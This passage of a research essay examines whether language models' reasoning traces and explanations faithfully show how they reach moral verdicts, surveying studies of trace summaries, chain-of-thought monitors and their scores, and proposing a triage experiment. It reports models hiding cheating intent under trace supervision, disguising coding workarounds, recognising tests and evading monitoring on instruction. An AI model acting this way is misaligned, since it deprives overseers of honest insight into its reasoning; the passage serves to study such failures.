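Much of that information, however, is available without self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so the replacement explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. A plausible medical reason for one diagnosis helps readers predict the next, whichever model wrote the reason. The models' own explanations kept a small but consistent advantage, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

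The explanations also helped partly by correcting the tendency of the readers, five other language models, to predict too many changes. Among cases where the answer had stayed the same, the share in which gpt-oss-20b predicted a change fell from 35 to 18 per cent once it had the explanation. Accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points for the two strongest readers and by 11 or 12 for the others.

The moral dilemmas produced the weakest result, an average gain of 6.0 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent for questions about diabetes. The gain was negative for all four Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen models. For Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4 per cent, with an interval from −44.9 to −17.4, which means that readers did much worse with the model's explanations than without them. Mayne and colleagues caution that the collections differ in difficulty and in many other ways, so the comparison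 can't show that moral content caused the low gain.

A model's explanation of its choice can be misleading. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Had it followed its stated principle, it would have continued and killed the women, but it spared the women in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar pair of answers.

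Each model answered each question only once, so chance could account for any single reversal, but it can't explain most of the overall shortfall. Mayne and colleagues repeated the questions with Gemma 3 27B and calculated that a reader who always knew its most common answer would have achieved a gain of 91 per cent, compared with the 35 per cent its explanations produced.

Mayne and colleagues found that readers made better predictions about the Qwen models from the explanation in the reply, which averaged 135 words, than from the full trace, which averaged 722. This may be because the prompt asked the model to explain its answer, so it had to pick out the features that mattered, whereas readers of the trace had to find those features themselves. Raising the reasoning effort helped readers slightly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not with GPT-5.2. Across eight commercial models, longer reasoning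 was associated with slightly less useful explanations, though harder questions could also explain that pattern.

### Reasons before and after the verdict

A short explanation differs from the trace in more than length. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) compared the reasons models give before a verdict with those they give after one. They used 640 trolley problems about a self-driving car with failed brakes, varying the age, gender, social status, fitness and number of the people in its way. They prompted models either to reason step by step and then choose, or to choose first and then give their reasoning.

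A second model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight types were outcome-based, such as saving the most lives or the longest remaining lifespan, and eight were duty-based, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. The score is the share of outcome-based reasons minus the share of duty-based ones, so it runs from −1 to +1.

| What the dilemmas varied | Score, reasons before the verdict | Score, reasons after it |
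|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| Social status | −0.042 | 0.103 |
| Fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 |
| Average | 0.052 | 0.230 |

About 53 per cent of the reasons given before the verdict were outcome-based (an average of 0.052), which is close to an even split, although the paper's summary describes this reasoning as mainly duty-based. After the verdict the share was about 62 per cent, and the shift appeared for every characteristic. Age, which is closest to the life-years question, drew the most outcome-based reasons in both conditions.

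The verdicts changed along with the reasons, so the shift in reasons may not mean that models decide on one ground and defend the decision on another. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they chose first. A model that has chosen to save one doctor instead of five criminals can't justify that choice by the number of lives saved, though it might cite the doctor's future contribution, which is also an outcome-based reason. Comparing only cases with the same verdict would show how much of the shift in reasons remains.

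Samway and colleagues also found that models' choices correlated more strongly with the reasons they gave before choosing than with those they gave afterwards. They take this as a sign that reasoning before the verdict is more faithful, but note that they can't establish causality. The correlation is across whole models, and shows that those which often mention the number of lives also tend to save more of them. A reader may still be unable to predict a particular choice from its trace.

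Mayne and colleagues' finding that readers predict better from short explanations than from traces doesn't contradict this. Their models sometimes explained before answering and sometimes after, and the readers had to extract a prediction from the text, which is harder when the text is long.

The reasoning in a trace also depends on whether it is built in or prompted. Samway and colleagues paired six reasoning models with similar ordinary models that were prompted to reason. In five of the six pairs, the built-in trace was more outcome-based than the prompted one. For example, the score was −0.09 for the prompted model Qwen 2.5 32B and 0.18 for the reasoning model QwQ 32B. Findings about how models reason through trolley problems when prompted may therefore not apply to models with a thinking mode.

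### The same principles for every case

A deliberation's tone may also be poor evidence of how seriously the model considered the case. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, the high-minded language of 13 models hardly depended on the prompt. Responses averaged 5.20 on Kohlberg's six-stage scale when the prompt asked for a direct answer, 5.48 when it asked for step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 when it asked the model to respond as a moral philosopher. The differences weren't statistically significant.

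The paper goes further and calls the responses to different dilemmas logically indistinguishable. Its measure can't support that claim, because it only assigns each response to a stage. One writer can oppose the life-years rule because every patient has an equal claim, and another can support it because a just society would agree to save as much life as possible. Both responses would probably be assigned to the top two stages. The official therefore can't predict from the stage which side the model will take, but might be able to predict it from the particular principle the model uses.

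The stages of justification and action were fairly closely associated overall (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), but some models showed mismatches under all three prompts, so asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't remove them. The paper suggests testing such models more directly with pairs of dilemmas in which the option that invites the loftiest language is the wrong one.

### Asking a model for its weights

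The babysitter's trace listed the considerations without their weights, which a model may be able to supply if asked. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with one kind of purchase or similar decision. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos. The options differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area for condos, and each character had a random weight for each attribute. The training examples showed the characters' choices but not the weights.

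The researchers then had the models make new choices and estimated from those choices how heavily they weighed each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report these weights. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, without the training, could hardly guess the weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about condos doesn't explain the result. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for characters outside those examples.

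None of these choices was a moral dilemma, and a researcher had just instilled the weights, whereas triage depends on weights the model already has. Plunkett and colleagues also tested weights the models already had, again on everyday choices. The correlations between the models' self-reports and their choices were 0.46 and 0.40 before the training in self-report and about 0.70 after it. Common sense could explain part of this match, because a model that chooses as most people would can also describe what most people care about. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspected or learned a matching description from training on the choices.

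A researcher could apply the same procedure to intensive care by having the model choose between many pairs of patients, estimating from its choices how much weight it gives to chance of survival, remaining years and disability, and comparing these weights with the ones it reports. If the model reported no weight for disability but its choices showed a large one, its account to the health authority would be false. If the two sets of weights matched, that would show that the model can report its weights when asked. Plunkett and colleagues tested what models can report on request, not what they write in a trace, so the model could still leave these weights out of 10,000 words about the life-years rule.

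## What deployed systems show of their deliberation

A researcher can compare a model's reported weights with its choices without reading a trace. Most other methods need the trace, which the health authority may never receive. Open-weight models return everything they write, but the health authority is more likely to use a commercial system, whose developer decides how much of the trace to release.

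### Full traces, summaries and hidden text

When Madur ran DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5 through the hosting company Together AI, the service returned their full traces. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models also expose theirs, but in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI tells companies that build on these models not to show end users the raw trace, because it might contain harmful content or reveal rules from the company's own instructions. Suppose a software firm instructs its triage assistant never to contradict the region's current protocol. The trace might give this rule as the reason for a "no", but the official wouldn't see it if the firm followed OpenAI's advice.

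The table shows what a customer could obtain from six models, based on Madur's settings and on documentation from Anthropic, the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the software company Docker.

| Model | Reasoning text returned | Control over length | Thinking off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, through Together AI | Full trace | On or off | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | Summary on request | Effort level | Yes |
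| Gemini 3 Flash | Thoughts on request | Thinking level | No, only "minimal" |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | Token budget (deprecated) or effort level | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None, unless the customer requests a summary | Effort level | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | None, unless the customer requests a summary | Effort level | No |

Madur doesn't specify whether Gemini's thoughts were a full trace or a summary. Even a request for a summary may return nothing. Madur called each model about 300 times in thinking mode but counted only 200 reasoning texts from GPT-5.5, so about a third of the calls to that model seem to have returned none.

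Researchers also have less control over how long newer models think. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 return an error if a customer sets a token budget or tries to turn thinking off. Effort levels replace budgets, and Anthropic describes them as defaults for how often and how deeply Claude thinks. At "low", Claude skips thinking on simple tasks, which might include a yes-or-no question about a single rule. At "high", it almost always thinks, and at "max" it always does, with no limit on depth.

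OpenAI lists seven levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max", but each model supports only some of them. Newer DeepSeek models have three. UK AISI's testing software converts a request for medium effort on those DeepSeek models into high effort, so a researcher who used it to compare medium with high would test the same setting twice.

Anthropic says that where a token budget still works on Claude, it limits the full trace, not the summary. The length of a summary therefore doesn't show how long the model deliberated. The bill is a better guide because, according to Docker, it covers all the thinking tokens, regardless of how much the customer sees.

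Auditors sometimes get more access by agreement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read its traces on two of those days. Apollo did not have this access for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

### What a summary can leave out

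In a hypothetical long trace on the sample case with patients A and B, the model first leans towards ranking patients by life-years, but drops the idea after considering the patient with the congenital condition. Later it considers whether B, who is Moroccan, would have family nearby to help her recover, and it mentions twice that the medical director knows these hospitals. It gives the bed to A. A second model summarises the trace in one sentence, stating that the first model compared survival with remaining years and gave priority to survival.

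The sentence is accurate, but it omits that the model first leaned the other way. Had the official known this, she might have asked again. It also omits the remark about B's family, the only sign that nationality had entered the reasoning. If she deletes the director's opinion from the request and the verdict changes, she can't tell whether the director's influence was missing from the trace or only from the summary.

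A summary can also make a trace seem to reveal more than it does. If the summarising model turned the two mentions of the director into "I gave weight to the director's view", passing remarks would look like a reason.

Madur's comparison of ethical labels with vocabulary suggests how much studying summaries instead of full traces could affect research. The labels matched the vocabulary in 58 per cent of the GPT-5.5 summaries that contained any of the listed words, compared with 92 per cent of the full traces from DeepSeek and Qwen. Differences in the models' training and in how much they write could also contribute to the gap.

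Summaries also complicate *MOREBENCH*'s scores for moral reasoning, which use full traces for open-weight models and mostly summaries for closed ones. About 39 per cent of its criteria check whether the text identifies a relevant consideration, so a model can lose points for a consideration that was part of its deliberation but is missing from the summary. The stricter version of the score, by contrast, favours shorter text, because it multiplies the result by 1,000 and divides it by the length in characters. A 10,000-character trace with an initial score of 60 would score 6, while a 1,000-character summary with an initial score of 40 would still score 40. *MOREBENCH* acknowledges that the two kinds of text are not strictly comparable and treats a summary as a kind of self-report.

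Researchers could use an open-weight model to measure how often summarising a reasoning trace removes a disclosure. They could plant a hint in the request, collect the full traces that disclose it, have another model summarise them, and count how many summaries still disclose it. The result would depend on the summariser, and outsiders can't run the summarisers that commercial developers use.

### How training can change what the model writes

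Even a full trace reflects what training rewarded. Training shapes the trace most directly when a grader scores the trace itself. OpenAI found that models often state in their traces that they plan to cheat on a task, but that strong supervision of the trace can teach them to hide this intention and keep cheating. In triage, a grader might penalise any trace that ranks patients by age. The model could satisfy the grader by no longer ranking patients by age, or by still doing so but writing about "capacity to benefit" instead.

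Developers therefore have a reason to keep graders from seeing reasoning traces. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant direct grading of this kind affected Astra. Outsiders can't check this because they would need to see the training code.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8 per cent of reasoning traces to the reward function, the code that scores a model during training. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, warns that misleading traces may then cause developers to mistake deliberate misbehaviour for an accident. Later models that learn from these traces could partly inherit the habit of writing misleading ones. Redwood also points out that Anthropic doesn't rely much on readable traces in its risk report and that these lapses don't represent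 its safety work as a whole. Exposure alone doesn't show how much the traces affected the scores, so the effect on what Claude writes about a moral question is unknown.

Even when graders never see the trace, rewards for the answer shape it indirectly, as Korbak and colleagues note. Astra may be an example. During reinforcement learning, it became better at following instructions about the style or content of its trace, although OpenAI believes that no significant grading of the trace took place. As this ability grew, Astra also became better at completing tasks without a trace. OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

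Developers also train models to reason from written rules. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI describes models that can reason about its safety policies when they respond to a potentially unsafe prompt. A model trained this way might recall a policy against discrimination in its triage trace and reject the life-years rule because of it. That trace could be faithful, but the training could also have separately taught the model to disfavor the life-years rule and to cite the policy. An outsider can't test this by deleting the policy, as she could with the director's remark in a request, because the model learned the policy in training.

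### OpenAI's measurements of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI states in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability here means how well a second model, the monitor, can work out what the first one did from what it wrote. It is close to disclosure but broader, since a monitor can also draw conclusions from clues that the model never presents as reasons.

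*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, divides its tests into three types. In an intervention test, researchers change the request, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer. In a process test, the model works on a problem with few routes to a solution, and the monitor judges which steps it took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor judges a measurable feature of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

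The score, g-mean², is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. If it flags 80 of 100 influenced answers and clears 90 of 100 uninfluenced ones, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every answer scores zero because it clears none.

OpenAI ran the tests itself, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. When the monitor was given only the request and the trace, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths. Most of the overall gap arose because Astra's traces were shorter, and sometimes empty or nearly empty, so they often lacked the evidence that the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when both models wrote at length. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) had already found that longer thinking is easier to monitor. This gives some reason to expect the same of long deliberations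 on triage, although the extra text there may be argument rather than evidence of what the model did.

Patient Opinion, a set of health queries, is an exception that bears directly on the medical director's remark. An intervention shifted Astra's answers, but the model's traces gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". The influence remained harder to detect than in Sol even when the traces were long. The invented trace about unreliable forecasts has the same pattern.

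Astra's final replies to these queries, however, cited the intervention more often than Sol's did. In Young's experiment, by comparison, models' traces mentioned hints far more often than their replies did. A new model's traces can reveal less than its predecessor's even when its replies reveal more, so the official should check both.

Some of the other differences come from the monitor, not Astra. On tasks where the model needed a user's consent before acting, most of the monitor's misses were disagreements with the grader about what counted as consent. On coding tasks that the model could complete only by cheating, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code restructuring, whereas Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing the rule. OpenAI considers this consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, though not necessarily with deliberate concealment.

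These tests cover coding, science questions, permission to act, sabotage and health queries. Health queries are the closest to triage, but they usually have a better answer on medical grounds, whereas the authority's question about life-years doesn't. Cheating is also easier for a monitor to detect than too much weight given to somebody's opinion. The fall in monitorability is therefore a reason for caution about Astra's traces on contested questions, but the tests didn't measure those traces.

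OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more than earlier models when it had to answer without writing a reasoning trace. Tests by UK AISI suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may be about ten times longer than before, measured by the time a person would need. If so, Astra is better able to reach a triage verdict before it writes anything, whatever its trace later contains. Astra also sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to.

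### A trace written to order

Users can now also shape Astra's trace more easily. In the post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI had treated it as reassuring that its earlier models could not follow instructions about their traces. The test gives a model an exam question and an instruction about its trace, such as to avoid certain words or write only in lower case. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 1.7 per cent.

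In one example, Astra was asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and dust floating in the air, then answered correctly, though nothing in that text could have supplied the answer. The question required only recall, and one that needs calculation would be harder to answer while writing about something else. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it depends on inside unrelated text.

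Astra may be able to reach a verdict on the life-years rule without written reasoning, much as it can recall a name without it. If the authority asks Astra to deliberate only in terms of patients' rights, it may write a trace that mentions only rights while still basing its answer on life-years. The official would then be treating a style of argument she had requested as evidence of the model's principles.

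OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in Astra's architecture don't explain this increase in control. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through some of the same layers more than once. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less concerned about Astra's own traces than about the precedent, since other companies may take the technique further until nobody can read their models' reasoning. The September measurements may not describe GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's developer documentation already uses in its examples.

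### When a model recognises a test

A model may also write differently when it suspects that it is being tested. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and searched the traces for signs of this suspicion. They appeared in 9.6 per cent of Astra's runs and 2.8 per cent of Sol's, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original work. In Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, Astra's traces included the suspicion in 41.1 per cent of samples at very high effort and 50.6 per cent at maximum effort. The longer traces at maximum effort may have made the model more suspicious, or given it more space to mention a suspicion it already had.

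The evidence is much less clear on whether the suspicion changed what Astra did. In the coding tasks, Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded cases in which either model had mentioned an evaluation, the difference was about 57 per cent, so stated suspicion doesn't explain Astra's better record. Unstated suspicion could still contribute. UK AISI found that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, but couldn't tell how far this affected its actions.

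OpenAI also uses a monitor to assess whether reasoning about oversight led to a model's behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment doesn't establish cause, because it relies on interpreting the trace. To establish cause, researchers would have to remove whatever prompted the reasoning about oversight and see whether the model acted differently.

These rates all come from studies of coding, deception and sabotage, so they can't be assumed to hold for moral dilemmas. But a trolley problem is easy for a model to recognise, and some researchers tell the model that it is being studied. Madur began the prompt by telling every model that it was taking part in a moral philosophy study. The same sentence appeared with thinking on and off, so it can't by itself explain why a verdict changed between the two. It could still have made all the verdicts more like textbook answers, or had more effect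 on a model that reasoned before answering.

A researcher could test this in the triage case by presenting the same facts once as a philosophy seminar exercise and once as a memo from the health authority, then comparing the verdicts and traces. A difference in verdicts might also be reasonable, since advice that an authority may act on calls for more caution than a seminar answer.

### Experiments that work from outside

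Of the earlier designs, changing the dilemma is the most informative on a closed system. If the verdict changes when the official deletes the director's remark, she can look for the remark's influence in the replies and any summaries. If a reply names the director as a reason, that is evidence that the system disclosed the influence to the user. If neither the replies nor the summaries mention the director, the official knows that the system did not disclose an influence to her, but she can't tell whether the trace mentioned it.

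An outsider can also compare effort levels, using the billed tokens to check that the model wrote more at the higher level. With GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, she can also turn thinking off. OpenAI has no plans to offer that setting for Astra, so there she can compare only shorter and longer traces. She can test whether readers can predict a model's choices from the explanation in its reply, and compare the weights the model reports giving each consideration with the weights its choices imply.

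OpenAI has released most of the datasets from its monitorability tests and the code that computes the score. Outsiders can run the full set on open-weight models. With a closed model, they can give a monitor the replies or the summaries of its reasoning, but a score based on summaries would measure the summariser as well as the model.

Forced answers, resampling from the middle of a trace, and transplants into the thinking block all require access to the raw reasoning text and a way to put altered text back. Probes and steering require access to the model's internal activity. As a partial substitute, researchers can turn thinking off, where the developer allows it, and ask the model to reason in its reply. They can then cut or rewrite that reasoning, return it in a new request, and record the verdict. This tests the influence of prompted reasoning, which may differ from the influence of built-in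 thinking. With Claude Fable 5, the method can't cleanly isolate the effect of the edit, because the model may think again, out of sight, after it reads the altered text.

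## A test for long deliberation on societal dilemmas

Most of the experiments so far apply one or two methods to fairly short traces. The study proposed below would combine the methods on a long deliberation about the life-years rule. All its results are invented.

The researcher uses an open-weight reasoning model because she needs to edit its traces and read its internal activity. The model receives the health authority's request and hospital data for the coming winter, and must answer yes or no.

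### Choosing the dilemmas

She needs more cases than the life-years rule to say anything about societal dilemmas in general. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) collects 345 high-stakes dilemmas from public websites. Its cases are long and detailed, whereas many earlier collections use three sentences or fewer. Each case comes with eleven descriptions of a "Character A" with particular values, and the model must judge whether this character would find an action acceptable. That question has a correct answer even when the dilemma itself has none. In one case, a bank teller has overpaid a customer by $900, and the action is to take the money back from the customer's account. A character who puts coworkers' jobs first would accept this.

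This tests how well a model applies someone else's values. A researcher can get the model's own verdict by leaving out the character, as Lee, Kwon and colleagues did when they measured default preferences. But only 39 of the 345 dilemmas concern government or politics, and the standard questions don't produce long deliberations (the thinking models' answers averaged 674.5 tokens).

The *CLASH* results give a reason to study when models settle on an answer. When a character valued both sides equally, the correct answer was "Ambiguous", but GPT-5 gave it only 24 per cent of the time. Traces that led to wrong answers were more often labelled as taking a side early and keeping to it than traces that led to correct ones. These labels describe the text, so they don't show when the model had settled on its answer.

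MoralChoice has 680 highly ambiguous dilemmas, but according to *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), each has only one short sentence of context. That gives a model little to deliberate about for 20,000 tokens. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) chose MoralChoice because its dilemmas were new, whereas trolley problems are probably in models' training data. But MoralChoice dates from 2023 and has since lost much of that advantage, so the researcher should write new cases and keep them offline until she has finished.

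Most policy benchmarks have other aims. The benchmark in *PolicyLLM* (2026) tests whether models understand American and Chinese policy, and *POLIS-Bench* (2025) notes that existing benchmarks don't adequately cover reasoning about competing values. An example in *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) is closer to what she needs. A city council with a limited budget must choose between upgrading an outdated hospital and restoring a polluted river. The choice would affect many people, and she could change one fact at a time, such as the number of people who drink from the river.

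She also needs dilemmas on which the model's verdict varies between runs, and human disagreement predicts this poorly. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, put 50 clinical dilemmas to 25 physicians and, ten times each, to 12 models. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70 per cent of the physicians chose the same option. The typical model gave the same answer in at least nine of ten runs on 82 per cent of the dilemmas, and models were no less consistent where physicians disagreed. A score for human consensus, such as the one in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), therefore won't find the cases she needs, so she has to run the model repeatedly on each candidate.

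### Yes, no or a lottery

The set of answers offered can hide an influence on a model's judgement. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models which of two patients should receive a kidney when one had a harmful habit, such as smoking, that may have contributed to the illness. In an earlier study, about 68 per cent of people chose the patient without the habit. Models chose that patient 9.4 per cent of the time with reasoning and 24.7 per cent without it. Most of the time they chose a third option, which was to decide randomly.

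A model might recommend a lottery both with and without the medical director's remark, even if the remark makes it less favourable to the life-years rule. Its verdicts would then not show the change, so the main experiment should allow only yes or no. A smaller experiment can add a lottery and the two kinds of alternative in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026): a compromise between the options, such as using life-years only when the difference between patients is very large, and an option that restructures the conflict, such as sending patients to a neighbouring region.

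The smaller experiment needs to name these alternatives. When Chandak and colleagues let models decline by removing the instruction to choose, about 99 per cent of responses still recommended one of the two options.

### Measuring the variation between runs

The researcher first runs the request 100 times without the director's remark. If the model answers no every time, she can't detect anything that pushes it further towards no, so she adjusts the facts, for example by raising the number of life-years the rule would save, until the model approves in 20 to 80 per cent of runs. She discards these runs and collects new ones, because the mix of answers may be partly due to chance. This screening limits her conclusions to questions on which the model's answers are split, so she should keep a few one-sided cases for comparison.

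Suppose the model approves the rule in 70 per cent of the new runs. Its internal activity before the first token is the same in every run, apart from tiny numerical differences, so the runs diverge only because the model picks tokens at random. She can therefore learn a lot by measuring the probability of "yes" at the end of each trace, before any sentence that announces the verdict.

If this probability is about 0.70 in every run, the differences between the traces don't affect the verdict, and the model picks it at random at the end. If the probability is close to 1 in 70 per cent of runs and close to 0 in the others, the verdict depends on something in the trace. That could still be a single early phrase that led to the thousands of words of argument after it.

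### Varying the length

She compares no trace with traces of 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 tokens. With no trace, one run is enough because she can read the exact probability of "yes" from the model. She collects 350 runs at each of the other lengths.

The model may stop long before 20,000 tokens. The hospital data should help it continue for longer by giving it a forecast to work out. She can also delete the marker that ends the trace and let the model continue, but the model may treat this as a hint to reconsider. She should therefore report separately on the traces that reached the full length unaided.

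For the filler control, she keeps the request the same but replaces the text in the thinking block with one of equal length that the same model wrote earlier for an unrelated task, such as planning a railway timetable. Both conditions use the same request, so an instruction to deliberate can't explain a difference between them. An irrelevant trace is odd and might itself affect the answer, so she also tries a neutral restatement of the request as filler.

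Suppose the probability of "yes" is 80 per cent with no trace, 79 per cent after 20,000 tokens of either filler, and 70 per cent after 20,000 tokens of reasoning. The content of the reasoning has then lowered the probability by about nine percentage points.

### Changing one feature at a time

Next she adds the sentence saying that the regional medical director opposes the rule. Approval after a long deliberation falls from 70 to 60 per cent. In another version, she replaces that sentence with an equally long one saying that the director has moved to a new office. If that also lowers approval to 60 per cent, the director's opinion isn't the cause.

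She also rewords the request without changing its meaning, to see how much the wording alone affects the answer. In a test of three models, Chandak and colleagues found that 3 per cent of decisions changed when they repeated a case, under 9 per cent when they paraphrased it, and 23 per cent when they reversed its ethical content. An effect no larger than that of a paraphrase would be weak evidence that the model responds to the director's view.

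Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, suggest also varying who makes the decision. Across 208 dilemmas about rare diseases, models favoured fairness when a committee was deciding, but gave more weight to the patient's benefit or wishes when a medical team or an individual was. Zhao and colleagues identified the decision-maker in cases that were already written, so the committee cases may have differed from the others in other ways. In the triage request, she can change only "our ethics committee will decide" to "the doctors on each ward will decide".

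### Scoring disclosure

When the request includes the director's remark, 140 of 350 runs end in "no". The researcher needs to know in how many of these 140 traces the model gives the director's opinion as a reason. A 20,000-token trace is about 13,000 words long and takes nearly an hour to read, so two people each reading all 140 would spend about 240 hours in total. She has a language model score every trace, and two people read a random sample in full.

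The readers don't know which feature the study is about and haven't yet seen the language model's scores. For each of ten features, including age, cost and the director's view, they record whether the trace gives it as a reason, only mentions it, or leaves it out.

Chandak and colleagues ran a similar check on replies rather than traces. Two reviewers examined 1,119 sentences and judged about 86 per cent of the language model's labels to be justified. That figure doesn't show how often the model missed something. False positives matter too, because if the scorer wrongly finds a disclosure in 5 per cent of the 140 traces, it adds seven to the count.

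The wording of the question can also affect the score. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalysed *MOREBENCH* and concluded that part of the benchmark's sceptical result depended on the wording and coverage of its scoring criteria. The researcher should therefore try at least two definitions of "gives as a reason" and report the results for each.

Suppose the model gives the director's view as a reason in 12 of the 140 traces. The remark lowered approval by ten points, so it produced at least 35 of the "no" verdicts, and in at least 23 of those the model didn't give the director's view as a reason. But the 95 per cent interval for the fall runs from about 3 to 17 points, or about 10 to 60 verdicts. If the remark produced only 10, all of them could be among the 12 in which the model disclosed its influence. So 350 runs per arm can be enough to detect the remark's effect but not to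 establish that the model leaves it out of its traces.

With 1,400 runs per arm and the same percentages, the interval would be 91 to 189 verdicts, and 48 traces would include a disclosure of the influence. At least 43 verdicts would then lack a disclosure, even at the bottom of the interval.

### Editing the traces

When models in the kidney experiment judged the patient highly responsible but still chose a lottery, most of their traces mentioned the responsibility, then set it aside for the sake of fairness. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the models deliberately refuse to act on responsibility, but the traces alone can't rule out a fixed preference for lotteries.

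In the triage study, the researcher first removes any sentence that states a verdict from the traces. She then tries all four combinations of request and trace, with and without the director's remark. She separately analyses traces that mention the director, because they make no sense when paired with a request that doesn't.

Suppose approval is 68 per cent when the model reads the request with the remark, followed by traces written without the remark. The remark's direct effect is then two points, and the other eight come from the change in the traces. Two points would normally be too small to detect with 350 runs, but she compares the same 350 traces under both requests and can read the exact probability of "yes" each time, so chance differences between traces cancel out.

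These transplants take little compute because the model writes only its verdict, but resampling takes far more. If she generates 100 continuations with a sentence and 100 without it, and each averages 10,000 tokens, testing one sentence takes 2 million tokens. So she should first use forced answers to find where the verdict seems to change, then resample sentences there. She should also resample a few sentences from elsewhere, in case the forced answers missed an important one.

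### Reading and steering the leaning

Probes need to be trained on many different requests. The model's activity before the trace starts is the same in all 350 runs of one request, so those runs provide only one training example from that point. *Where Paths Split* (2026) used about 32,000 examples from the ETHICS benchmark to find parts of a model linked to moral reasoning, and 14,167 everyday dilemmas from Reddit to compute steering directions. No collection of policy dilemmas described here is nearly that large. The researcher could train a probe on everyday dilemmas, then check whether it predicts verdicts on policy questions.

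To test whether an early leaning shapes the argument, she steers the model towards "yes" only while it reads the request. Suppose the model now argues for the life-years rule in its traces, and approval rises to 85 per cent. She then gives the unsteered model the same request followed by those traces. If approval stays near 85 per cent, the leaning changed the verdict through the written arguments. If approval falls back to 70 per cent, the leaning changed the verdict directly, and the arguments only reflected it. As a control, she repeats the test with an unrelated steering direction of the same strength.

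### How many runs?

Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of mistaking a chance difference between two sets of runs for a real one. They also want a good chance, often 80 per cent, of detecting a real effect, which they call the power of the test. The number of runs needed in each arm is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent level, and 0.84 to 80 per cent power. For 70 and 60 per cent:

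n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 353

So she needs about 350 independent runs per arm, or about 14 million tokens for two arms at 20,000 tokens a run. To tell 70 per cent from 65 per cent, she would need about 1,370 runs per arm. Hosseini and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues used ten runs per condition for each model. With that many, she could reliably detect a fall in a single case only if it were at least roughly 50 points.

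Testing many features raises the risk of a false positive. If she tests ten features that have no effect, each at the 5 per cent level, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will appear to have an effect. She should name her main comparison before she starts. If all ten are equally important to her, she can test each at the 0.5 per cent level, which takes about 600 runs per arm.

### Many runs of one dilemma

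Even a million runs on the life-years rule would show only how the model responds to that request, because every run has the same facts, wording and readily available arguments. The director's remark might lower approval of this rule by ten points but have no effect on the council's choice between the hospital and the river.

For an average over K dilemmas with m runs per arm on each, the variance of the estimated effect is roughly:

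variance = (T² + 0.45 / m) / K

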